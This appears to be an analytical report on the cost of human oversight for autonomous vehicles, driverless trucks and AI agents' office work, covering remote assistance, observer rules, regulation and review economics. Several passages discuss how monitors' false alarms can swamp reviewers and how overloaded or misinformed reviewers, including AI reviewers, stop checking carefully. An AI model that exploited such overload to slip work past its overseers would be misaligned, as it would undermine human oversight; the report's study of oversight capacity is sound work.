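Waymo's update works similarly by giving the whole fleet information that assistants would otherwise have to supply car by car. Grouping saves less for cars, because each intersection has its own traffic. Grouping also adds risk, because one wrong answer affects 200 tasks. But the reviewer has time to be careful, since half an hour on the shared decision is a twentieth of the time that separate answers would take.

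The fault may also lie in the software that decides what to escalate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers when most actions are harmless. If agents take 10,000 harmless actions an hour, a monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, and each flag takes three minutes to review, the load would occupy five reviewers full time. If a faulty update raised the rate to 5%, the load would occupy 25, but the rule would provide only ten.

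Pausing is usually less disruptive for agents than for cars because a waiting agent doesn't block a street, but missed deadlines and half-finished work still hurt the company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when requests exceed it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers.

Without such a limit, reviewers may keep up by checking less carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each escalation and finds that sending everything to that person can be less safe than sending only some of it. The result comes from a simulation, not observations of people, but it suggests that a short queue can be misleading, since reviewers who approve everything at a glance also have no backlog.

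## When a person is required by a manufacturer or by law

Sometimes a truck maker or a government, rather than the operator, decides how many people the work needs. Better software may then save no money, depending on the requirement. A rule that requires one person in every vehicle costs the same per mile however well the vehicle drives, but the cost of a training requirement for remote assistants falls as the vehicles need fewer assistants.

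### Aurora's observers

Aurora began hauling freight in Texas without a driver at the end of April 2025. A couple of weeks later Paccar, which owns the truck makers Kenworth and Peterbilt, asked Aurora to put observers back in the cab. Trucking Dive reported that Paccar was concerned about prototype parts in the truck. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, maintained that the observer wasn't necessary but respected the request, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025).

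Aurora continued to count these trips as driverless because the person in the cab wasn't driving. Its *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reported more than 20,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2025, and its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reported more than 250,000 by January 2026. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, put the total at 440,000 by June. Aurora was still paying someone to sit in the truck for most of those miles.

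The observers added little to Aurora's losses. Even at a truck driver's full pay and benefits, $1.028 a mile, they would have cost about $450,000 over the 440,000 miles. Aurora lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone. But as long as the observers stayed, Aurora couldn't offer its customers a saving on labor.

Aurora avoided the problem by buying tractors from another maker, International, and hiring the engineering company Roush to fit them with Aurora's second-generation equipment. In its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora promised that these trucks would run without a "partner-requested observer". They started work between Dallas and Houston in July 2026 with nobody behind the wheel. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reported that Aurora planned to use them on all ten of its driverless routes, and that the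 new equipment should cost at most half as much as the old and last a million miles.

The change took effect slowly. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reported that 25 Aurora trucks were running in late July, and only a handful were the new model. Aurora expected about 200 by the end of the year. According to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026), Roush aimed to be building 1,000 of them a year by then.

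Other truck makers had not yet agreed to let their trucks run without a person on board. Paccar's chief executive, Preston Feight, said in July 2026 that the company did not yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks, and Volvo's driverless service was not due until early 2027. Their consent matters because Aurora wants truck makers to install its system on the assembly line, which is a better way to produce thousands of trucks than retrofitting. A truck maker has less reason than Aurora to hurry, because someone else pays the observer and a crash could damage the truck maker's reputation and bring lawsuits.

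Aurora's largest announced order depends on trucks that need no observer. Hirschbach Motor Lines, a freight carrier, plans to add 500 of them in 2027 and 2028. Paxton calls this a purchase agreement, but CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial report, calls it a memorandum of understanding, which is usually less binding than a firm order. Aurora's revenue was $2 million in the second quarter, and it expected $8 million in the fourth. Aurora (2026) reported nearly $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments. The company's operations used $225 million in the second quarter, and at that rate the money would last a little over five quarters.

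### What an observer does to the cost per mile

An ordinary truck costs $2.336 a mile to run, including $1.028 for the driver. A self-driving truck with an observer has the same fuel, tire and vehicle costs, plus the cost of the self-driving equipment and remote staff. If the observer costs as much as a driver, the self-driving truck is more expensive by the full cost of that equipment and staff.

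CFi.CN reports that Aurora aims to charge at least $2 a mile when it supplies the whole service, and at least $0.85 when the customer owns the truck and subscribes to the driving system. A subscriber would replace a driver who costs $1.028 a mile with software that costs at least $0.85, saving at most 18 cents a mile. The table applies the subscription price to an average truck and compares the result with Bot Auto's stated cost of $1.89 a mile.

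| Cost per mile (ordinary truck: $2.34) | Nobody aboard | Observer at half a driver's cost | Observer at a driver's full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot Auto's stated cost | $1.89 | $2.40 | $2.92 |
| Average truck with Aurora's subscription | $2.16 | $2.67 | $3.19 |

Neither case saves money, even if the observer costs half as much as a driver. For automation to save money at Bot Auto's cost, the observer would have to cost less than 43% of what a driver does, or about $20 an hour including benefits. With Aurora's subscription, the limit is about $8 an hour. Including the cost of transfer hubs would lower both limits.

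An observer also limits how far the truck can go in a day. Aurora expects its fleet of 200 to earn about $80 million a year, or $400,000 a truck. To earn that at $2 a mile, each truck would have to cover 200,000 miles a year, more than twice the average. The route from Fort Worth to Phoenix is about 1,000 miles, or 16 hours at highway speed, which is too long for one person to watch the road. The truck would have to stop for the observer to rest, as trucks do for drivers, or carry a second observer.

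Each truck must carry one observer until Paccar, or whoever else requires the observer, is satisfied, even if the driving system improves. The observer's cost per mile depends on wages and the truck's speed.

### A duty that only a person could perform

US trucking law does not explicitly require a person in the cab, but it gives the driver duties that are hard to perform from anywhere else. For example, when a truck stops on the road or the shoulder for any reason other than traffic, the driver must switch on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, set out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles, in front of and behind the truck. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's notice *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for Exemption* (2026) describes this rule and Aurora's request to use flashing amber beacons on the cab instead.

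The agency had refused an earlier request from Waymo and Aurora in December 2024 (FMCSA, 2024). It then allowed the beacons under a series of short waivers, starting in October 2025. A year later it granted a five-year exemption (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*). The official notice is Federal Register document 2026-20734 (PolicyRisk, *Trucks Get Green Light for Flashing Amber Brake Lights*). The exemption covers Aurora and other operators that meet its conditions, but not ordinary trucks (Cruz, 2026, *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*). A Level 4 vehicle drives itself without human help within set limits, such as certain roads and weather.

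Aurora's figures from the first waiver show how expensive it is to keep someone available for a rare task. Over three months, 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles, and their beacons flashed for a total of nearly ten hours. Placing the triangles takes only a few minutes of each of those hours. Putting a person in every truck, at a driver's full cost, would have come to about $514,000, or more than $51,000 for each hour the beacons were on.

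Shared crews would be cheaper for a large fleet if the rules allowed them to do the driver's job. A crew that has to arrive within ten minutes can cover about 20 miles of highway, so the 230 miles between Houston and Dallas would need 12 crews. With one person per crew, at $30 an hour around the clock, they would cost about $3.2 million a year, whether they served one truck or hundreds.

It is less clear whether beacons protect other drivers as well as triangles do. The agency cited Aurora's own roadside study when it refused the first request. FMCSA's *Cover Letter to Aurora Operations Inc* (2026) reports that a lower percentage of drivers responded to the beacons than to triangles in five of the study's eight scenarios. The waiver added conditions on when the beacons must start and how long they must flash, and required a backup power source. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association,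 which represents truckers who own their vehicles, still questioned the beacons' safety when the agency granted the exemption.

Aurora argues that triangles can blow over, and that beacons spare someone from walking along the edge of a highway. It also reported no collisions involving a truck with its beacons on, but that record covers only ten hours. It is statistically consistent with a true rate as high as one collision every three or four hours. The risk is probably much lower than that, but the study of drivers' responses is more informative than the lack of collisions.

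The exemption allows equipment to replace a human duty, so the cost per mile falls as the equipment gets cheaper. By law, the exemption can be granted only if the alternative is likely to achieve at least the same level of safety. An operator still faces some risk, because the exemption lasts only five years and the agency doesn't have to renew it.

More federal rules may follow. In September 2026, the US Department of Transportation published a strategy that includes plans for driverless-truck regulations, freight corridors across state lines and national safety standards (Lockridge, 2026, *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*). *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) describes these plans as a path from limited deployments to broader use. None of the plans sets a number of people per truck.

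### California's trucks

California had no legal route to driverless trucks until April 2026, when it opened its roads to tests of heavy autonomous trucks. In August, Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies to receive permits, according to *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026). The Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, is suing the state's Department of Motor Vehicles over the regulations.

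The first stage requires a test driver in each truck, but only temporarily. A million test miles with a driver aboard would cost about $1 million in pay, less than 0.5% of what Aurora spent on research and development in the second quarter of 2026. A developer can treat that as a cost of entering the market, but a permanent requirement would remove the saving that makes the market worth entering.

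California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have permanently required a trained human operator in every autonomous vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Under either bill, a truck's labor cost would have been the same no matter how well it drove itself.

Fong (2026), in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*, reports that Congress was considering the Build America 250 Act, a transportation bill that would override state laws on autonomous trucks and create a national framework. A single state's rule can affect an entire long-distance trip. If California required an operator on board, a truck going from the warehouses east of Los Angeles to Fort Worth would need one at least as far as the state line, and the operator would then have to get home.

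### China's one operator for three vehicles

In December 2023, China's Ministry of Transport published trial guidelines that let fully self-driving taxis run without a safety operator on board in city-approved areas, provided the company had at least one remote safety operator for every three vehicles. For freight trucks, the guidelines called in principle for a safety operator on board.

The ratio has since loosened. Human Progress (2026), quoting the newsletter The AV Market Strategist, reports that the robotaxi company Pony.ai had reached 20 vehicles per remote operator by its earnings call for the first quarter of 2025 and aimed for 30 by the end of that year. Waymo may not be ahead of Pony.ai on this measure. The newsletter presents Waymo's ratio of 43 as evidence of a large lead, but the Chinese rule appears to count only moving vehicles, and Waymo had about 20 of those per operator.

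At the $30 an hour and 17 mph used earlier for US robotaxis, an operator costs 59 cents per vehicle mile when supervising three vehicles, 9 cents when supervising 20, and 6 cents when supervising 30. Chinese wages are lower, but the proportions are the same. A company saves two thirds of the driver's cost at the original ratio of one operator to three vehicles and 95% at Pony.ai's ratio of one to 20, so most of the benefit of loosening the rule comes well before a company reaches 30 vehicles per operator.

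The original ratio looks strict for operators who only answer requests. If each vehicle needs help 3% of the time, an operator responsible for three vehicles is busy for 9% of a shift. The ratio is more reasonable for operators who must watch the road continuously, since one person could safely monitor up to five vehicles in the Coventry University experiment. A regulator therefore has to decide what operators must do before it can choose a sensible ratio.

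Traffic safety was only one reason for the Chinese rule. The newsletter also mentions the political sensitivity of job losses among millions of taxi drivers. A ratio that leaves operators idle makes sense as a way to limit job losses.

### Standards for the people instead of their number

In March 2026, after investigating remote assistance, Senator Markey announced that he would introduce legislation on where assistants work, how long signals may take to reach them, what qualifications they need and what companies must report (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The announcement did not mention the number of vehicles per assistant. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported that he was still working on the bill and had asked the national road safety regulator to investigate the companies' practices.

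Such standards would raise the cost of each assistant, but the operator could still employ fewer of them. A ban on overseas staff would cost Waymo the 3 cents a mile estimated earlier, and a license requirement that raised every assistant's pay from $30 an hour to $45 would add 4 or 5 cents a mile. Both amounts would shrink if the cars needed less help.

A limit on signal delay could force a company to buy better network service or move its staff closer, but the number of assistants could stay the same. Reporting costs little by comparison, and it would give outsiders the request rate, which they currently lack and need to judge the companies' staffing.

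Some evidence suggests that qualifications matter. All the companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this. If a car can follow a wrong answer, its safety depends partly on the competence of the person answering. The incident doesn't show, however, that an American license would have prevented the mistake.

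The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to a much wider range of systems. Article 14 requires developers of systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Another article requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

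Article 14 sets a minimum number of people in only one case. When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or other physical features, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Unlike China's ratio, this rule sets the number of people per decision, not per machine. If each check takes five minutes at $30 an hour, two checks cost $5 a match. A system that produced half as many false matches would need fewer checks, so checking would cost less.

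Article 14 mostly doesn't apply to driverless cars and trucks. The EU's vehicle-approval rules cover them instead, though the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it revises those rules.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that human oversight would cost the user of a high-risk system about €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

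At €30 an hour, that sum pays for about three to five hours a week. The Commission evidently expected someone to check a system from time to time rather than stand by throughout. Whether this is realistic depends on how regulators and courts interpret "effectively". A company that screens a few hundred job applications a year could stay within the estimate, but if it screened a million, examining each for one minute would take almost 17,000 hours and cost about €500,000.

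### How the cost changes as vehicles improve

The table compares these kinds of requirement for 2,000 moving robotaxis, with the same wage and speed as before. Each vehicle needs help for 3% of its driving time in the first column and 1.5% in the second. Where the operator may choose its staffing level, the numbers follow the square-root rule from the previous section. The outcome standard is hypothetical and allows no more than 1% of requests to arrive when every assistant is busy.

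| Requirement | Cost per mile, help 3% of the time | Cost per mile, help 1.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 cents | 4 cents |
| Outcome: at most 1% of requests wait | 7 cents | 4 cents |
| Qualification that raises pay by half | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| One operator per 20 vehicles | 9 cents | 9 cents |
| One operator per three vehicles | 59 cents | 59 cents |
| One person in every vehicle | $1.76 | $1.76 |

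The outcome standard needs 80 assistants instead of 76 in the first case and 45 instead of 41 in the second, so rounding hides the difference. The qualification costs more than a ratio of one to 20 at first, but less once the vehicles improve. A regulator that wants to keep costs down should therefore consider the next few years of progress as well as the cost when the rule starts.

Fixed ratios also affect how much a company invests in better software. Halving the need for help saves this fleet about 3 cents a mile, or $9 million a year, if it can reduce its staff. Under any of the fixed ratios in the table, the fleet saves nothing on wages. The company may still want better software to avoid crashes and delays, but lower wage costs are no longer a reason to pay for it.

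### The case for a fixed number, and the case against

Supporters of a fixed number can point out that little is known about how trucks perform with nobody aboard. Aurora reports no collisions attributed to its system in 440,000 driverless miles. But Fong puts deaths in US trucking crashes at more than 5,000 a year, and large trucks cover roughly 300 billion miles a year, so there is about one death per 60 million miles. Aurora's total is less than 1% of that distance. Observers were also present for most of Aurora's miles, so the record is weak evidence of how the trucks would do alone.

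A headcount rule is also easy to enforce, because an inspector can count people at desks or look into a cab. An outcome standard requires reliable data about waiting times, mistakes and near misses, and the companies that Markey questioned refused to publish even the frequency of requests. Without that data, a regulator may reasonably prefer a headcount rule because it can check compliance, even though an outcome standard would be less crude.

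Extra people can also help when many vehicles get into trouble at once. At one operator per three vehicles, the fleet of 2,000 would have 667 people on duty. The blackout in the example created enough work for about 180 people, so 76 assistants fell far behind, but 667 could have handled it. But they would have cost an extra $155 million a year, and enabling the cars to park safely by themselves would probably have cost much less.

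Accountability is a weaker argument for requiring a fixed number of people than it first appears. Someone in the cab can speak to the police, place warning triangles and perhaps prevent a crash. But a rule can make a company responsible for its vehicles without requiring an employee in each one, and a remote operator who is one of hundreds may have little control over what went wrong. Fong argues that road safety comes from regulation and social investment as well as technical ability. This supports strong rules, but not necessarily rules about the number of people.

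The argument about jobs is more direct, because a required headcount does preserve them. Having 667 operators on duty instead of 76 means staffing 591 more posts around the clock, which takes almost 2,500 full-time jobs. The public would face higher fares or fewer robotaxis as a result. Paying drivers directly could protect their incomes at the same cost and leave them free to do other work, but a government may find it easier to pass a staffing rule than to fund such payments. For trucks, requiring a qualified driver would also use up workers who are already scarce. Fong describes a shortage made worse by a crackdown on licenses issued to foreign nationals and by stricter English tests.

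The main objection to a fixed ratio of operators to vehicles is that it is unrelated to the vehicle's safety. One operator for three vehicles is far too many for software that needs help 3% of the time and too few for software that needs it half the time. A company with poor software could comply while its cars waited for help, and a company with excellent software would still need just as many operators. If the driverless vehicle is safer than a human driver, a rule that makes it too expensive to use also leads to more deaths.

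Ending the requirement once there is enough evidence would answer much of this objection, and this approach suits trucks in particular. If human drivers have one death per 60 million miles, a new system would need about 180 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. Two hundred trucks covering 200,000 miles a year each would need four and a half years, and observers at a driver's full cost would add $185 million. Less serious crashes are much more common, so a regulator could learn from them sooner and at a lower cost. It could stop requiring observers in stages as the evidence came in, starting with the routes and weather in which the trucks had driven most.

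## Pricing human review of an AI agent's work

A company that uses AI agents for office work can usually decide for itself how much of their output a person checks. Checking a piece of work carefully can take a large part of the time needed to produce it, though the reviewer, unlike a safety observer, doesn't sit idle. The saving depends on how long the check takes and how often the draft passes. Whether to check at all also depends on what a missed error would cost.

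### How much of the saving survives review

The cost formula from *GDPval*, in which an expert reviews a model's draft and redoes the task if the draft fails, also works for time. The speed-up over an expert working alone is

**speed-up = *H* ÷ (*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*)**

Here *H* is the time the expert needs for the task, *M* the time the model needs, *R* the time a review takes, and *w* the share of drafts that pass. Across 220 tasks, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. For GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, *M* was about 4.5 minutes and *w* was 39%, the share of the time graders preferred its work to a human expert's. An expert who reviews one draft and does the task by hand if it fails needs 360 minutes per task on average, which is 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. An expert who keeps asking for new drafts until one passes needs 291 minutes, which is 1.39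 times as fast, and spends 280 of them on reviews.

The expert's own work costs $361 a task, a review costs $86, and GPT-5's draft costs about 76 cents. Trying the model once cuts the cost of a task by a factor of 1.18, saving about $54, and trying it repeatedly cuts the cost by a factor of 1.63.

These 2025 results imply a break-even point that is still useful. An expert spends 113.5 minutes getting and reviewing a draft, and saves 404 minutes if the draft passes. A model therefore saves time only if more than 28% of its drafts pass. For the older GPT-4o, 12.5% passed, so using it made experts slower, even though its drafts cost about 5,000 times less than the experts' own.

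The table keeps the other times fixed and raises the share of drafts that pass.

| Drafts that pass | Minutes per task | Speed-up | Review's share of the time | Speed-up if reviews took half as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 | 1.1 | 30% | 1.3 |
| 80% | 194 | 2.1 | 56% | 2.9 |
| 95% | 134 | 3.0 | 82% | 5.1 |
| 100% | 114 | 3.6 | 96% | 6.8 |

If someone reviews every draft, the speed-up stays below 3.6 even with a perfect model. Without review, the speed-up would be about 90. At a pass rate of 95%, perfecting the model would save another 20 minutes per task, while halving the review time would save 55 minutes.

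OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5, so the lower rows reflect current models better than the first. A model needs a pass rate of 78% to double the expert's speed and 95% to triple it. Where a newer score falls on this scale depends on whether it counts ties as successes. The highest score in the original test, 47.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, includes ties, but the 39% for GPT-5 counts only wins.

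The standard for passing is also stricter than many companies would apply. Even a usable draft fails if the grader doesn't prefer it to the expert's version. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing drafts, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the company redoes only the drafts with those two ratings, about 18% of all drafts fail and the speed-up is 2.2, with no improvement in the model.

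A failed draft may also need only a small repair. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) varies the assumed repair work from none to a complete redo, which gives GPT-5 a speed-up of between 1.12x and 3.56x.

The review time is uncertain too. The 109 minutes come from graders who were new to the task and had at least two pieces of work to compare. A manager who set the task might need much less. But the test gives the model complete instructions, which someone in an ordinary office would have to write. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse. If writing full instructions takes the expert an extra 30 minutes, the limit for a perfect model falls from 3.6 to 2.8.

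### When a review is worth its cost

The speed-up of 90 without review leaves out the damage done by bad drafts. At a pass rate of 95%, one draft in 20 fails. To catch and fix it, the company spends 2,180 minutes on 20 reviews and another 404 minutes redoing the task, or about 43 hours in all. Reviewing every draft therefore makes sense only if a failed draft would do more than 43 hours' worth of damage. At a pass rate of 80%, the threshold is about 16 hours. Both figures assume that the reviewer catches every failure, which is optimistic.

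Most failed drafts do far less damage than that, so the case for review may rest on a few very bad ones. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's failures were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. That is roughly 1.8% of all its drafts. If each catastrophic draft would otherwise cost the company more than about $5,000, catching these alone would justify spending $86 to review every draft. *GDPval*'s speed and cost figures don't include such losses.

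A company can also have a draft partially reviewed. In Lijo's model, the reviewer decides how long to look. A draft contains an error with probability *q*. If there is one, the reviewer needs *κ* (kappa) minutes on average to find it, and the chance of finding it in the next minute stays the same until it is found. An error that the reviewer finds takes *R* minutes to repair (*R* now means repair time, not review time). An error that the reviewer misses takes up *c* minutes of somebody's time later.

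The first minute of checking has a chance of about *q* ÷ *κ* of finding an error, and finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if the error rate is above

***q*† = *κ* ÷ (*c* − *R*)**

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair, and 600 to fix if it goes unnoticed. A reviewer should therefore check a model's work only if the model's error rate is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

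Above the threshold, each extra minute is less likely than the last to find anything, because the reviewer may already have found the error. The reviewer should stop when another minute would cost more than it is expected to save. The best checking time is

***κ* × ln(*q* ÷ *q*†)**

With the figures from the example, this gives the following results.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts with an error after the check |
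|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

When a model's drafts improve, the reviewer checks them less. This saves the reviewer time, but the finished work contains just as many errors until the model is good enough to go unchecked. The limit of 3.6 in the previous calculation assumes 109 minutes of review however good the drafts are, so it can change as the model improves.

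Making errors easier to find shortens checking and lets fewer errors through. If the agent links each figure to its source and this cuts the search from 5 minutes to 2.5, the best checking time for a model with a 10% error rate falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and the share of errors that escape falls by half.

### Which assumptions matter

The constant 0.85% depends on a search that gets steadily less productive but never ends, whereas many real checks end when the reviewer finishes a fixed list of lookups. Lijo tested the model on such a task, using AI reviewers instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs containing nine figures, some of which Lijo had deliberately made wrong. Under the instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error.

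The reviewer checked more when Lijo told it that errors were more common, as the model predicts. But in 96% of reviews it looked up either everything or nothing, instead of adjusting gradually. A full check caught every planted error, so errors did not escape at a constant rate. For work with a short checklist, comparing the cost of a full check with the expected cost of an error is simpler and probably a better guide.

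The model also assumes that the reviewer sets the checking time in advance. If the reviewer instead stops at the first error, the escape rate falls from 0.84% when 2% of drafts have errors to 0.60% when 30% do, which makes little practical difference. The model further assumes that a draft has at most one important error and that repairs never introduce a new one. These assumptions are harder to defend for long documents or large pieces of software.

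A more important assumption is that the reviewer knows how often the model is wrong. In the example, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are spends about 12 fewer minutes per draft on checking and repair, but misses enough extra errors to cause a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor loses only 7 minutes. When the error rate is uncertain, checking too much therefore wastes less time than checking too little.

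The AI reviewers checked too little when Lijo misled them about the error rate. Errors appeared in 30% of the briefs, but Lijo told one group that the rate was 3%. That group looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of its finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo gave the true rate, no finished brief contained one. Under the values set in the instructions, the misinformed reviewers saved 21 minutes a brief but caused 135 minutes of damage. This result doesn't show how people would behave, but it suggests that replacing a human reviewer with another AI model leaves the same problem of knowing how far to trust the draft.

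For the stopping threshold to be right for the company, the reviewer must also count the cost of a missed error as their own. A reviewer whose manager measures drafts reviewed per hour, while another department deals with the complaints, has a reason to stop too early.

Companies often don't know how much an escaped error costs, but they can calculate how much it would have to cost to change their decision about using an agent. If an agent saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three more errors per 100 tasks, it saves time overall as long as each error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. Lijo applies this calculation to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task the researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. One group finished 11.5 minutes sooner than consultants without AI but was wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. For that group, GPT-4 saved time overall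 only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

### Showing that a model can go unchecked

Before a company stops checking a model's drafts, it has to check enough of them to know that the error rate is below the threshold. If the true error rate were 0.85%, the chance of *k* drafts in a row without an error would be 0.9915 to the power *k*, which falls below 5% at 352 drafts. Lijo therefore calculates that a company needs to audit 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the model is good enough. As a rule of thumb, the number of drafts is 3 divided by the threshold.

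These audits can require little extra time. Suppose the company now spends 12.3 minutes checking each draft and a thorough audit takes 20 minutes (an invented figure). The audits then add about 45 hours of work, which the company recovers after skipping the check on about 220 drafts.

Passing the audit is harder. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% is good enough to go unchecked, but it has only a 17% chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row. Even a model with an error rate of 0.1% would fail about 30% of the time. The company can allow for a few errors by auditing more drafts, but it should decide how many drafts to audit before it starts, so that it can't keep testing until the model passes by luck.

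The company needs more audits when errors do more harm. If an undetected error loses the company 100 hours instead of 10, the threshold falls to 0.08% and the company needs almost 3,600 clean drafts. A firm that produces a few dozen such documents a year could never collect enough evidence. The results also apply only to the kind of task the company audited, and it may have to start again when the supplier replaces the model.

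Less evidence is needed when the threshold is higher. In Lijo's experiment, about 67 clean briefs would have been enough to show an error rate below 4.5%. The smaller model that drafted the briefs, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. Having Sonnet review its drafts cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and the review corrected nothing.

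### Quick checks and slow ones

*GDPval*'s formula can be rearranged to show what share of the original cost a company saves:

**share saved = *w* − (cost of the draft + cost of review) ÷ cost of doing the task**

For GPT-5, this is 39% minus 24%, or 15%. When the draft costs almost nothing, the saving depends on how much judging the work costs compared with doing it.

Commercial images are a favorable case, because a person can often see at a glance that one is wrong. Ji, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ServImage*, collected 1,070 design jobs, worth $295,000 in total, that clients had paid for on two Chinese freelance platforms. They gave the same jobs to 16 image models, and trained annotators decided which results a client would have accepted. In one calculation, a model tries every job first and designers redo only the jobs it fails. With the best model, Google's Gemini-Banana-Pro, this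 saves 81.7% of what the designers charged. (The main text credits a Midjourney model, but the detailed results give this figure to Google's.)

Ji and colleagues leave out the cost of having people check the images, but including it makes little difference. If someone spends five minutes on each of the 2,046 images at $30 an hour, the checks cost about $5,100 and the saving falls only to 80%. The checks would have to cost $118 an image to eliminate the saving.

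The cost of review matters more for cheap jobs. Portrait work, such as changing the background of an ID photo, sold for an average of $56, and Gemini-Banana-Pro earned a quarter of the money available. The same five-minute check reduces the saving on portraits from 25.5% to about 21%. Choosing a model by category would help more, since Kling-v2 earned 64% of the portrait money.

Quick judgments may be unreliable. Two independent annotators agreed on whether a client would pay for an image only 68% of the time, and a third settled the rest. A company using one reviewer would therefore send clients some images they would reject, and pay designers to replace others the clients would have accepted. The study also treats each image as accepted or rejected, although real clients often ask for changes. The 80% figure is probably too high for a working design service, but even several rounds of checking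 would leave a large saving on the more expensive jobs.

Automation with human review saves much less when the work is labeling text for social science. To check whether a model has correctly classified a message as sarcastic or polite, a person has to read the message and classify it, which is the original job. The company therefore saves money only on the messages it leaves unreviewed.

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) estimates the cost of adding human review to Jev, a model that chooses from a list of labels and reports its confidence in the choice. In tests on 18 public sets of labeled text, Jev got 61% right on the median task, at a cost of $0.027 per 1,000 items. If people label every item on which Jev's confidence is below 0.9, they handle about 62% of the items and accuracy rises to 94.4%. The total cost per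 1,000 items then rises to $31 if a human label costs 5 cents, or $625 if it costs a dollar.

These figures assume perfect human labels and use human prices that Ibrahim and Zaki assumed rather than measured. Having people label everything at the same prices would cost $50 to $1,000, so the model saves about 38%. The much larger gap between $31 and $0.027 reflects a difference in accuracy as well as the price of review, because the cheaper labels are wrong 39% of the time.

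Each extra correct label costs nearly twice as much as a human label, or about 9 cents when a human label costs 5, because many of the items people review already had correct labels. Raising the threshold to 0.95 brings accuracy to 97.2%, but the last few corrections cost about 20 cents each. A researcher can stop raising the threshold when another correction would cost more than a correct label seems worth.

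The arrangement also depends on Jev being less confident when it is wrong, which it was on most tasks. But on a task about empathy in online support conversations, it reported a confidence of at least 0.9 for 78% of the items and got only 38% of those right. A person reviewing the other 22% would miss most of the errors. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend testing the confidence scores on a small hand-labeled sample for each kind of judgment. This adds a fixed cost, which is small when there are a million items to judge but could exceed the savings when there are only a few hundred.

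A stronger model can also take the difficult cases. When Ibrahim and Zaki sent items below a confidence of 0.8 to Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for that model alone, at 56% of its cost. This costs less than a dollar per 1,000 items, but it can't be much more accurate than the stronger model. If the work needs 95% accuracy on these tasks, the options are still to pay people or not use the labels.

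| | Cost of checking, relative to doing the job | Jobs a person sees | Saving compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial images, best model | 2% (assumed) | 100% | 80% |
| Professional tasks, GPT-5 | 24% | 100% | 15% |
| Text labels, Jev | 100% (assumed) | 62% | 38% |

The last row shows larger savings than the second only because people never see 38% of the labels, and its results are less accurate than human work would be.

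### Customer service and the escalation rate

In customer service, an AI agent can answer customers directly and pass only some inquiries to staff. Nobody reviews the agent's replies before customers read them.

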